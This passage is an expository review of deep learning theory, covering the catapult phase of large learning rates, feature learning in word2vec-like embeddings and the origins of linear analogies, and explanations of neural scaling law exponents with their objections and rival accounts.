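A deep nonlinear network may not behave like this toy model, so Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the predicted phase boundaries experimentally. They used wide networks and a squared-error loss throughout. The predicted critical learning rate, 2/λ₀, was 6.25 for a fully connected network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, and 0.18 for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. λ stayed constant when the learning rate η was below the critical rate. When η was above it, λ ended up below 2/η, as predicted, although in the residual network it rose first. The loss rose and fell again in fewer than 10 steps.

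The upper boundary fit less well. Networks with ReLU kept training up to about 12/λ₀, which is six times the critical rate instead of twice. The group conjectured that this is typical of ReLU networks and that ReLU may reduce the curvature by some further mechanism, but they had no derivation, and the 12 is a fitted number.

They also expected networks to generalize best in the catapult phase, since other researchers had found that flatter minima often go with better test performance. When every network trained for the same number of steps, the best learning rate was always above 2/λ₀ and often close to the maximum. That comparison slightly favors large learning rates, because a network with a tiny one hardly moves in the same number of steps. The group therefore also compared networks at equal values of steps × η, lowering the learning rate to the same final value in each. The residual network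 still did best above 2/λ₀. A convolutional network did equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy had no correlation with curvature. Large learning rates thus did at least as well as small ones in these tests, but it is doubtful that flatness explains why they help.

Another experiment connects the catapult to the kernel theory. The group trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 512 MNIST images and replaced it with its linear approximation after 10 steps. For learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, the linear model then matched the full network's accuracy. In this case, the strong feature learning ended almost immediately, and the rest of training was lazy again, with a new kernel.

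Lewkowycz and colleagues compare the boundaries between phases to transitions in water and ferromagnets. The comparison holds in two respects. The change at the critical learning rate, η_crit = 2/λ₀, becomes sharper as the width n grows, and a series in 1/n cannot describe what happens beyond it because all the terms become equally large. The time needed to reach a given loss also diverges, in proportion to 1/|η_crit − η|. But the exponent of 1 comes from a single number passing −1, the factor by which each step multiplies the error, while the exponents in a magnet come from a huge number of parts acting together. Just below the critical rate this factor is −(1 − δ), with δ = λ₀(η_crit − η), so training takes about 1/δ steps. The upper boundary is also not universal, since it depends on φ.

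The catapult phase also depends on the loss function. In *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) studied the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. They proved that a linear network with one hidden layer has a catapult phase when its data consist of two identical inputs with opposite labels. A predictor with no hidden layer has no catapult phase, so the effect needs at least two layers of weights multiplied together. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, the three phases do not apply, because the loss keeps falling as the weights go to infinity. This is a serious restriction, because large networks can usually separate their training examples. Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that networks in practical classification tasks tended to generalize best in the catapult phase.

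### An infinite-width limit with moving features

Another way to get strong feature learning is to take a different limit. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out such a limit for deep networks in 2021, and it is the kind that Simon and colleagues recommend as a starting point. In the tiny network it means dividing the output by n instead of √n, so that f = u·v/n, and multiplying the learning rate by n to compensate. The equations for small steps become

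df/dt = −λ(f − y) and dλ/dt = −4f(f − y),

which are the same as before except that the 1/n has gone. Now λ² − 4f² stays constant. Learning the answer 1 from a start at 0 takes λ from 2 to √8, or about 2.83, at any width. With the earlier scaling and a width of 1,000, it rose only to 2.001.

The frozen kernel therefore results from how theorists scale the weights as they widen the network, not from width itself. This weakens the case for treating feature learning as a finite-size correction. But when the scaling lets the kernel change, O₃, O₄ and the rest no longer shrink with width, so theorists cannot cut off the chain of equations and have no general solution like the one for the fixed kernel.

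### Which features? The case of word embeddings

λ measures how much the kernel changes, but not what the network has learned about its data. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) calculates the features learned by a close relative of word2vec, a word-embedding algorithm from 2013. Dhruva Karkada, a physicist at Berkeley, did the calculations and experiments, while Bahri helped set the aims and oversee the project.

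Word2vec gives each word i a vector w_i of d numbers. Training increases the inner product w_i·w_j for words that occur near each other in text and decreases it for pairs picked at random. Karkada and colleagues simplified the loss in two ways. They kept only the terms of its Taylor series up to (w_i·w_j)², and they weighted the word pairs so that all of them count equally. Apart from constants, the loss is then

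Σ_ij (w_i·w_j − M_ij)², where M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

P_ij is the probability that words i and j occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their individual frequencies. M_ij is 0 if the two words occur together as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. Training now amounts to approximating the known table M with only d numbers per word. The best solution uses the d eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and these eigenvectors are the features.

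If the vectors start out very small, gradient descent learns the eigenvectors one at a time. The strength of each grows along an S-shaped curve from its initial value s² to its eigenvalue m, and this takes a time of about

τ = (1/m) ln(m/s²).

With s² = 0.0001, a feature with eigenvalue 10 appears at time 1.2 and one with eigenvalue 1 at time 9.2. Karkada and colleagues proved this for vectors that start aligned with the eigenvectors. For random starts, they gave a derivation that they expect can be made rigorous.

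They trained both algorithms on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and d = 200. On a standard test of analogies (man is to woman as king is to what?), word2vec scored 68.0% and the simplified version 65.1%. Finding the eigenvectors of M directly, without training, gave 66.3%. Theorists had previously used the table log(P_ij/P_i P_j), known as pointwise mutual information or PMI, which word2vec would reproduce if d were unlimited. Its best approximation with 200 numbers per word scored 8.4%. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs of words that never appear together, so rare pairs dominate the fit.

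The strongest features were also easy to interpret. The words closest to the first were common names such as "scott" and "michael", while those closest to the second and third concerned government and location, respectively. By the hundredth feature, the closest words had no obvious theme. This is real feature learning, because the vectors move far from their random starting values and align with structure in the data. But word2vec is a favorable case because it has no nonlinear φ, and the group did not test models of state-of-the-art size.

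### Why analogies work

The vector king − man + woman is close to the vector for queen, although the training objective doesn't require this. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explained it with a model of language in which each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, written as +1 or −1. Each attribute independently affects which other words a word tends to appear with. In the simplest version, agreement between two words on attribute k multiplies their chance of occurring together by 1 + s_k, and disagreement multiplies it by 1 − s_k.

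The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term per attribute. The PMI table then has at most d + 1 nonzero eigenvalues, and each word's vector is a linear function of its attributes. King is (royal, male), man is (common, male) and woman is (common, female). Subtracting man from king and adding woman gives (royal, female), which is exactly queen. Without the logarithm, the table P_ij/(P_i P_j) has further eigenvectors that stand for products of attributes, and they spoil the analogies when the vectors are long enough to include them. Korchinski and colleagues found the same difference on Wikipedia, using 19,544 analogies. Accuracy was higher with the logarithm, and it leveled off at high dimension instead of falling.

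This seems to contradict the 8.4% that Karkada and colleagues got from the PMI table. But in the attribute model, every pair of words can co-occur as long as every s_k is below 1. For the Wikipedia test, Korchinski and colleagues added 0.01 before taking the logarithm, which removes the infinities. The explanation of analogies therefore depends on a correction like this when applied to real text.

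The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that analogies still work when researchers delete every sentence containing both halves of a pair, such as king and queen. Deleting those entries changes the table by an amount of order 2^(d/2), where d is the number of attributes, while the table's important eigenvalues are of order 2^d. With 20 attributes, that is about a thousand against a million. The information about gender is spread over the whole vocabulary, and the direct pairs contribute very little. When the group removed the pairs from their Wikipedia table, accuracy hardly changed. In simulations with 12 attributes, analogies also still worked after the group added noise and removed 85% of the words. The model does not include words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes that form hierarchies.

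### From yes-or-no attributes to circles

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, with Karkada as first author and Bahri as last, extends the method to attributes that vary continuously, such as time of year. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. Each row of M is then a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of any such table are sines and cosines. The strongest pair goes through one cycle per year, so a plot of the months along those two directions is a circle. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with the interval, the nth harmonic has an amplitude proportional to

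1/√(1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is the range of the decay in units of half a year. For σ = 1 the second harmonic is about half as large as the first. Historical years do not wrap around, and for them the same calculation gives an open, rippled curve.

The predicted shapes matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and also the internal representations of large language models, which the theorems do not cover. As with king and queen, the circle of months survived when the group deleted every co-occurrence of two months. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

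The match with language models is good evidence that simple pair statistics shape their representations, but these models also use context. An embedding has a single vector for "May", whether it means the month or the verb. When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, a language model's representations of the months become more circular from one layer to the next. The theory does not yet explain how this happens.

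## How much of neural scaling laws does the theory explain?

The word-embedding theory predicts which features a network will learn, but not how fast its loss falls as the data grow. Bahri had worked on that problem earlier with Ethan Dyer and Jaehoon Lee of Google and with Jared Kaplan and Utkarsh Sharma of Johns Hopkins University. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), they argue that a loss can follow a power law for two reasons, each of which applies to both data and model size, giving four regimes. The abstract of the journal version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2024, has the same regimes and explanations.

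### Four regimes

Let D be the number of training examples and P the number of parameters, which in a deep network grows roughly as the square of the width n. Bahri and her co-authors increase either D or P while the other is fixed or so large that it is effectively infinite.

| What grows | The other resource | Type of scaling | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Small network of fixed size | Variance-limited | Gap to the limit ∝ 1/D |
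| Width | Small dataset of fixed size | Variance-limited | Gap to the limit ∝ 1/n |
| Data | Effectively infinite network | Resolution-limited | Loss ∝ D^(−α) |
| Parameters | Effectively infinite data | Resolution-limited | Loss ∝ P^(−α) |

The "gap" is the difference between the loss and the value it would reach if the growing resource were infinite. The exponent of 1 applies to this gap rather than to the whole loss. Suppose a small network has a loss of 0.6 after training on 1,000 examples, and would have a loss of 0.5 with unlimited data. Doubling the data halves the gap, so the loss falls to 0.55, an improvement of only 8%. Ten times the original data gives a loss of 0.51.

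### Why the variance-limited exponent is 1

The simplest possible model predicts the same number every time. If it learns that number by averaging D noisy measurements with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/D around the true mean. The expected squared error on a new measurement is then exactly σ² + σ²/D, which approaches σ² as D grows, with a gap proportional to 1/D.

Similarly, a network's training loss and its gradients are averages over D examples, so they differ from their infinite-data values by random amounts of order 1/√D. If the trained network depends smoothly on these amounts, one can expand its test loss in a Taylor series. The linear term averages to zero over draws of the training set, and the quadratic term is proportional to the variance, which is of order 1/D. For width, the argument starts from the infinite-width solution, around which the outputs of a width-n network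 have variance of order 1/n.

All of this depends on smoothness. Bahri and colleagues did not prove the result for training in small batches, though they expect it to hold if the batch size and other settings stay fixed. An expansion in 1/n fails in the catapult effect, and they kept the learning rate low enough to avoid that effect in their width experiments.

They tested the prediction in small, controlled settings. To test scaling with dataset size, they trained networks with only about a thousand parameters, mostly three layers of eight neurons, on much larger datasets. To test scaling with width, they trained networks with two hidden layers, with widths from 64 to 11,585, on 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for several image datasets, for fully connected and convolutional networks, and for both squared-error and cross-entropy losses. In another test, on features from a large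 pretrained network, the exponent deviated from 1 when they used very little regularization (a penalty on large weights). They suspected that double descent, a peak in the loss where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, was interfering.

This is good evidence for the argument, since the same number appeared in quite different systems. But a network eight neurons wide is too small for practical tasks.

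### Distances on a data manifold

The resolution-limited argument is about the distance between neighboring examples. If D points lie at random on a line segment, the typical distance between neighbors shrinks like 1/D. On a square it shrinks only like 1/√D, and on a d-dimensional surface like D^(−1/d), so halving the distance takes 2^d times as many points.

Suppose that the right answer is a smooth function F of the input, and that the trained network f is right on every training example. For a new input x, let x̂ be the nearest training example. The two functions agree at x̂ and can change no faster than some fixed rates K_f and K_F, so

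|f(x) − F(x)| ≤ (K_f + K_F) |x − x̂|.

Bahri and colleagues proved that if the loss is at most proportional to this error, its average falls at least as fast as D^(−1/d). They proved the same bound for parameters, assuming that a network with P parameters can match F at P points.

A bound of this kind permits the loss to fall much faster, and they expect that it usually does. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, which means that it fits F with flat pieces. Over a region of size r, a good flat fit misses only the curvature of F, so its error is of order r². The squared error is of order r⁴. Since r shrinks like D^(−1/d),

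L ∝ D^(−4/d).

In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, first submitted in 2020, Sharma and Kaplan (2022) gave this estimate for scaling with the number of parameters, P. *Precision Machine Learning* generalizes it by replacing the flat pieces with polynomials of degree k, so that the typical error falls as P^(−(k+1)/d). Flat pieces have k = 1, so the squared error again falls as P^(−4/d).

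The difference between the proved bound and the expected estimate is enormous when d is large:

| Dimension d | Data needed to halve the proved bound | Data needed to halve the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 9 | 512 times | 4.8 times |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion times | 1,024 times |

For d = 40, the estimate gives α = 0.1. This is realistic, since *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) reports that exponents are often around 0.1 across many architectures, tasks and datasets. The theorem alone gives 0.025, so the agreement with practice depends on the unproved part of the argument.

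Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is that the rate K_f does not grow as the network fits more examples, which the theorem does not guarantee. The second is that the inputs determine the answers. This is not true of text, where several different words could come next, so the loss cannot fall below a certain floor even with unlimited data. At most, the theory can describe the part of the loss above that floor.

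### Kernel spectra and the duality

For kernel machines, which include infinitely wide networks trained in small steps, one can calculate the exponents instead of estimating them. The eigenvectors of the kernel are patterns in the data, and their eigenvalues often fall as a power law, λ_i = i^(−(1+α_K)). With D examples, the machine learns roughly the first D patterns. The loss that remains is the sum of the other eigenvalues,

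L(D) ≈ Σ_(i>D) i^(−(1+α_K)) ≈ D^(−α_K)/α_K.

(The 2021 paper mistakenly gives the prefactor as α_K instead of 1/α_K, which does not affect the exponent.) This shortcut is accurate when α_K is large. For the general case, Bahri and colleagues used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials, and found the same exponent.

The dimension of the data affects the exponent α_K through the kernel's eigenvalues. On a circle, the patterns are sines and cosines, as in the months-of-the-year example. In d dimensions, the number of waves with frequency up to k grows like k^d, so the i-th pattern has a frequency of about i^(1/d). A kernel with t continuous derivatives cannot give much weight to high frequencies, so its eigenvalues must fall at least as fast as i^(−(1+t/d)). If they fall at exactly this rate, α_K = t/d.

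Both arguments therefore make the exponent inversely proportional to d, although the numerator is 4 in one and depends on the kernel in the other. The condition in the kernel argument also matters, because an infinitely smooth kernel satisfies the bound for every t, and its loss need not follow a power law.

In these linear models, data and parameters are interchangeable. The full problem can be pictured as a table with a row for every possible input and a column for every feature. Training on D examples means keeping only D rows, and limiting the model to P parameters means keeping only P columns. Swapping rows and columns turns the formula for L(D) into the one for L(P), so α_D = α_P = α_K. Bahri and colleagues call this a duality. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with features from EfficientNet-B5, a pretrained image network, and the loss depended on the number of features in the same way as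 on the number of examples.

The calculation also assumes that the right answers give equal weight, on average, to every pattern. This is true by construction if a random model from the same family supplies the answers. With real CIFAR-10 labels, it was roughly true only for the two best-performing sets of features the group examined. On real labels, fully trained networks also had significantly larger exponents than models with fixed features. Feature learning apparently changes the exponent, and a theory of fixed kernels cannot predict by how much.

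### Tests of the resolution-limited exponent

In the cleanest test of 4/d, a "teacher" network with random weights labels the data and a "student" network learns from those labels, so the experimenter can choose d. Bahri and colleagues drew inputs from cubes with 2 to 9 dimensions and trained students twice as wide as their teachers. The measured exponents closely matched 4/d, which falls from 2 in two dimensions to 0.44 in nine, as did those from experiments with model size. But the data satisfied the theory's assumptions almost perfectly, and the dimensions were far below 40.

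For real images, the group trained a convolutional network and a wide residual network on standard datasets, estimated d from the distances between nearest neighbors, and compared it with 4/α_D. They reported that the relationship was "less clear." This is a serious gap, because d is the only property of the data in the formula. The estimates of d may be poor, the images may not lie on a single smooth surface, or the labels may not vary smoothly across it. The experiment does not show which of these explanations is correct.

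It is also somewhat unclear which manifold's dimension to measure. The paper relates the exponent to the manifold formed by a trained network's representations, and in her later seminar Bahri spoke of the "learned data manifold." If d is the dimension of that manifold, researchers can measure it only after training a network, which makes the formula more useful for explaining an exponent than for predicting it.

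Some indirect tests agreed better with the theory. When Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones, the loss changed but the exponent did not visibly. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images strongly affected the exponent. Both results fit the manifold account, because merging classes leaves the images where they were, while noise pushes them off the manifold in every direction. The group concluded that networks may mostly be learning the shape of the input data, whatever the task.

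Architecture also affected the exponent, which on CIFAR-10 rose with width until it leveled off but changed little between depths of 10 and 40 layers. The formula has no term for width, so if the theory is right, either narrow networks are outside the regime it describes or they represent the data with a different d. The first explanation is more natural, because the derivation assumes far more parameters than examples.

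### Which exponents are universal?

Only the variance-limited exponent is universal in the physicists' sense. It is 1 for any data and any architecture, as long as the limit exists and is smooth. The resolution-limited exponents vary between datasets, and Bahri and colleagues acknowledge that this regime is closer to how people train real networks. So the theory predicts a definite exponent in the regime that is less useful to practitioners, while its formula for the resolution-limited regime depends mainly on a quantity that is hard to measure. Bahri and colleagues suggest that resolution-limited exponents may depend only on "macroscopic" properties of the data, such as dimension or the kernel's spectrum. That would be a weaker universality, in which very different datasets with the same dimension share an exponent.

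*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) later described universality in whole training curves. After rescaling, the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve. This happens across datasets and architectures, including transformers (the networks behind language models) trained to predict the next word or part of a word. The curves stop matching when the training settings do not scale properly with model size, so engineers can use a mismatch to detect bad settings. However, the explanation assumes the power law and does not account for the value of its exponent.

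### Objections to the four regimes

It is possible to object that these are not really separate regimes. On this view, one resource is the bottleneck and the loss follows its power law, while the other resource adds a correction that shrinks as that resource grows. For a wide network with limited data, this means roughly

L(D, n) ≈ A D^(−α) + B/n,

where A is a constant and B may depend on D. The term with D^(−α) is resolution-limited, the term with 1/n is variance-limited, and the same network has both.

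This seems right, and it mostly corrects the vocabulary. In 2023 Bahri described the classification as based on the mechanisms behind the scaling, and two mechanisms can operate at once. But this means that identifying a network's regime requires specifying which resource is about to grow.

A more practical objection is that engineers usually enlarge their models and datasets together, so the loss never settles toward a fixed limit and the exponent of 1 has limited relevance to their plans. The exponent still matters when one resource is fixed, for example when a hospital has only a few hundred scans of a rare disease and wants to know whether a wider network would help.

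Even then, the exponent may not stay at 1 throughout training. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* credits Bahri and colleagues with demonstrating the 1/n convergence, but points out that networks trained for a long time have other exponents, with examples from images and Wikipedia text. The 2021 width experiments ran for only 100 to 500 steps. A reasonable defense is that long training on plentiful data makes model size the bottleneck, and that the theory never predicted an exponent of 1 in that case. But the theory has no variable for training time, so it can't be used to predict when the change happens.

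An idealized model of smooth functions may also apply only partly to language models. Text consists of discrete symbols, and the experiments in the 2021 paper used images and synthetic data. However, Sharma and Kaplan tested their version on GPT-type language models. A language model also turns words into vectors, so the idea of a surface makes sense for its internal representations even if it doesn't for the text itself. The argument could therefore apply to language, but given the trouble with images, estimates of d are unlikely to be good enough to predict the exponents for language models.

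### Other explanations of the exponents

A power law in the loss can arise without a manifold. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* proposes that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, such as separate facts or skills, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the k-th most used chunk is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+a)), then a network that has learned the first m chunks still fails on the rest, whose frequencies sum to an amount proportional to m^(−a).

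This is the same sum as for kernel eigenvalues, with frequencies in their place. A straight line on a plot of loss against model size therefore cannot show which account is correct. The two accounts can differ in how loss scales with data. If the network needs some fixed number of examples of a chunk to learn it, then it learns roughly D^(1/(1+a)) chunks from D examples, so the exponent for data is a/(1+a) while the exponent for parameters is a. Under the duality, the two exponents should be equal. When a is 0.1, the exponent for data is 0.091, and it would take very careful measurements to tell these apart.

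Both accounts may be right about different data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* combines them using percolation theory, the physics of how random links join points into clusters. Depending on the conditions, the data form either one dominant manifold or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The separate clusters serve as discrete skills.

*Investigating neural scaling laws emerging from deep data* tests the geometric part on a single branching cluster with a known fractal dimension of 4. The learning method copies the answer of the nearest training example, so its error is proportional to the distance to that example, and its squared error should fall as D^(−2/4). The measured exponent was 0.49, close to the predicted 0.5, and it didn't depend on the number of coordinates used to describe the points. The distance argument evidently works even when the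 data do not lie on a smooth surface. But a nearest-neighbor rule learns no features, so the experiment doesn't show whether the argument holds for neural networks.

*Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a rival account from 2026, attributes much more to the architecture. In this account, the loss of a language model with the best ratio of width to depth falls as P^(−1/3), where P is the number of parameters. Data and parameters should grow in proportion, so the loss falls as the inverse sixth root of computation. Halving the loss therefore takes 8 times the parameters and 64 times the computation. These exponents agree well with measurements on language models. The explanation relies on general properties, such as the function that converts a model's outputs into probabilities and the fact that usually only a few next words are likely.

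An exponent of 1/3 is much larger than 0.1, but some of the difference may come from how researchers fit their curves, because subtracting a constant floor from the loss makes the remaining power law steeper. The accounts differ more clearly on what happens when the data change. If the architecture and a few broad properties of text determine the exponent, it should be nearly the same for two languages, or for prose and computer code. If the manifold account is right, the exponent should change whenever d does, as it did when Bahri and colleagues added noise to their images.
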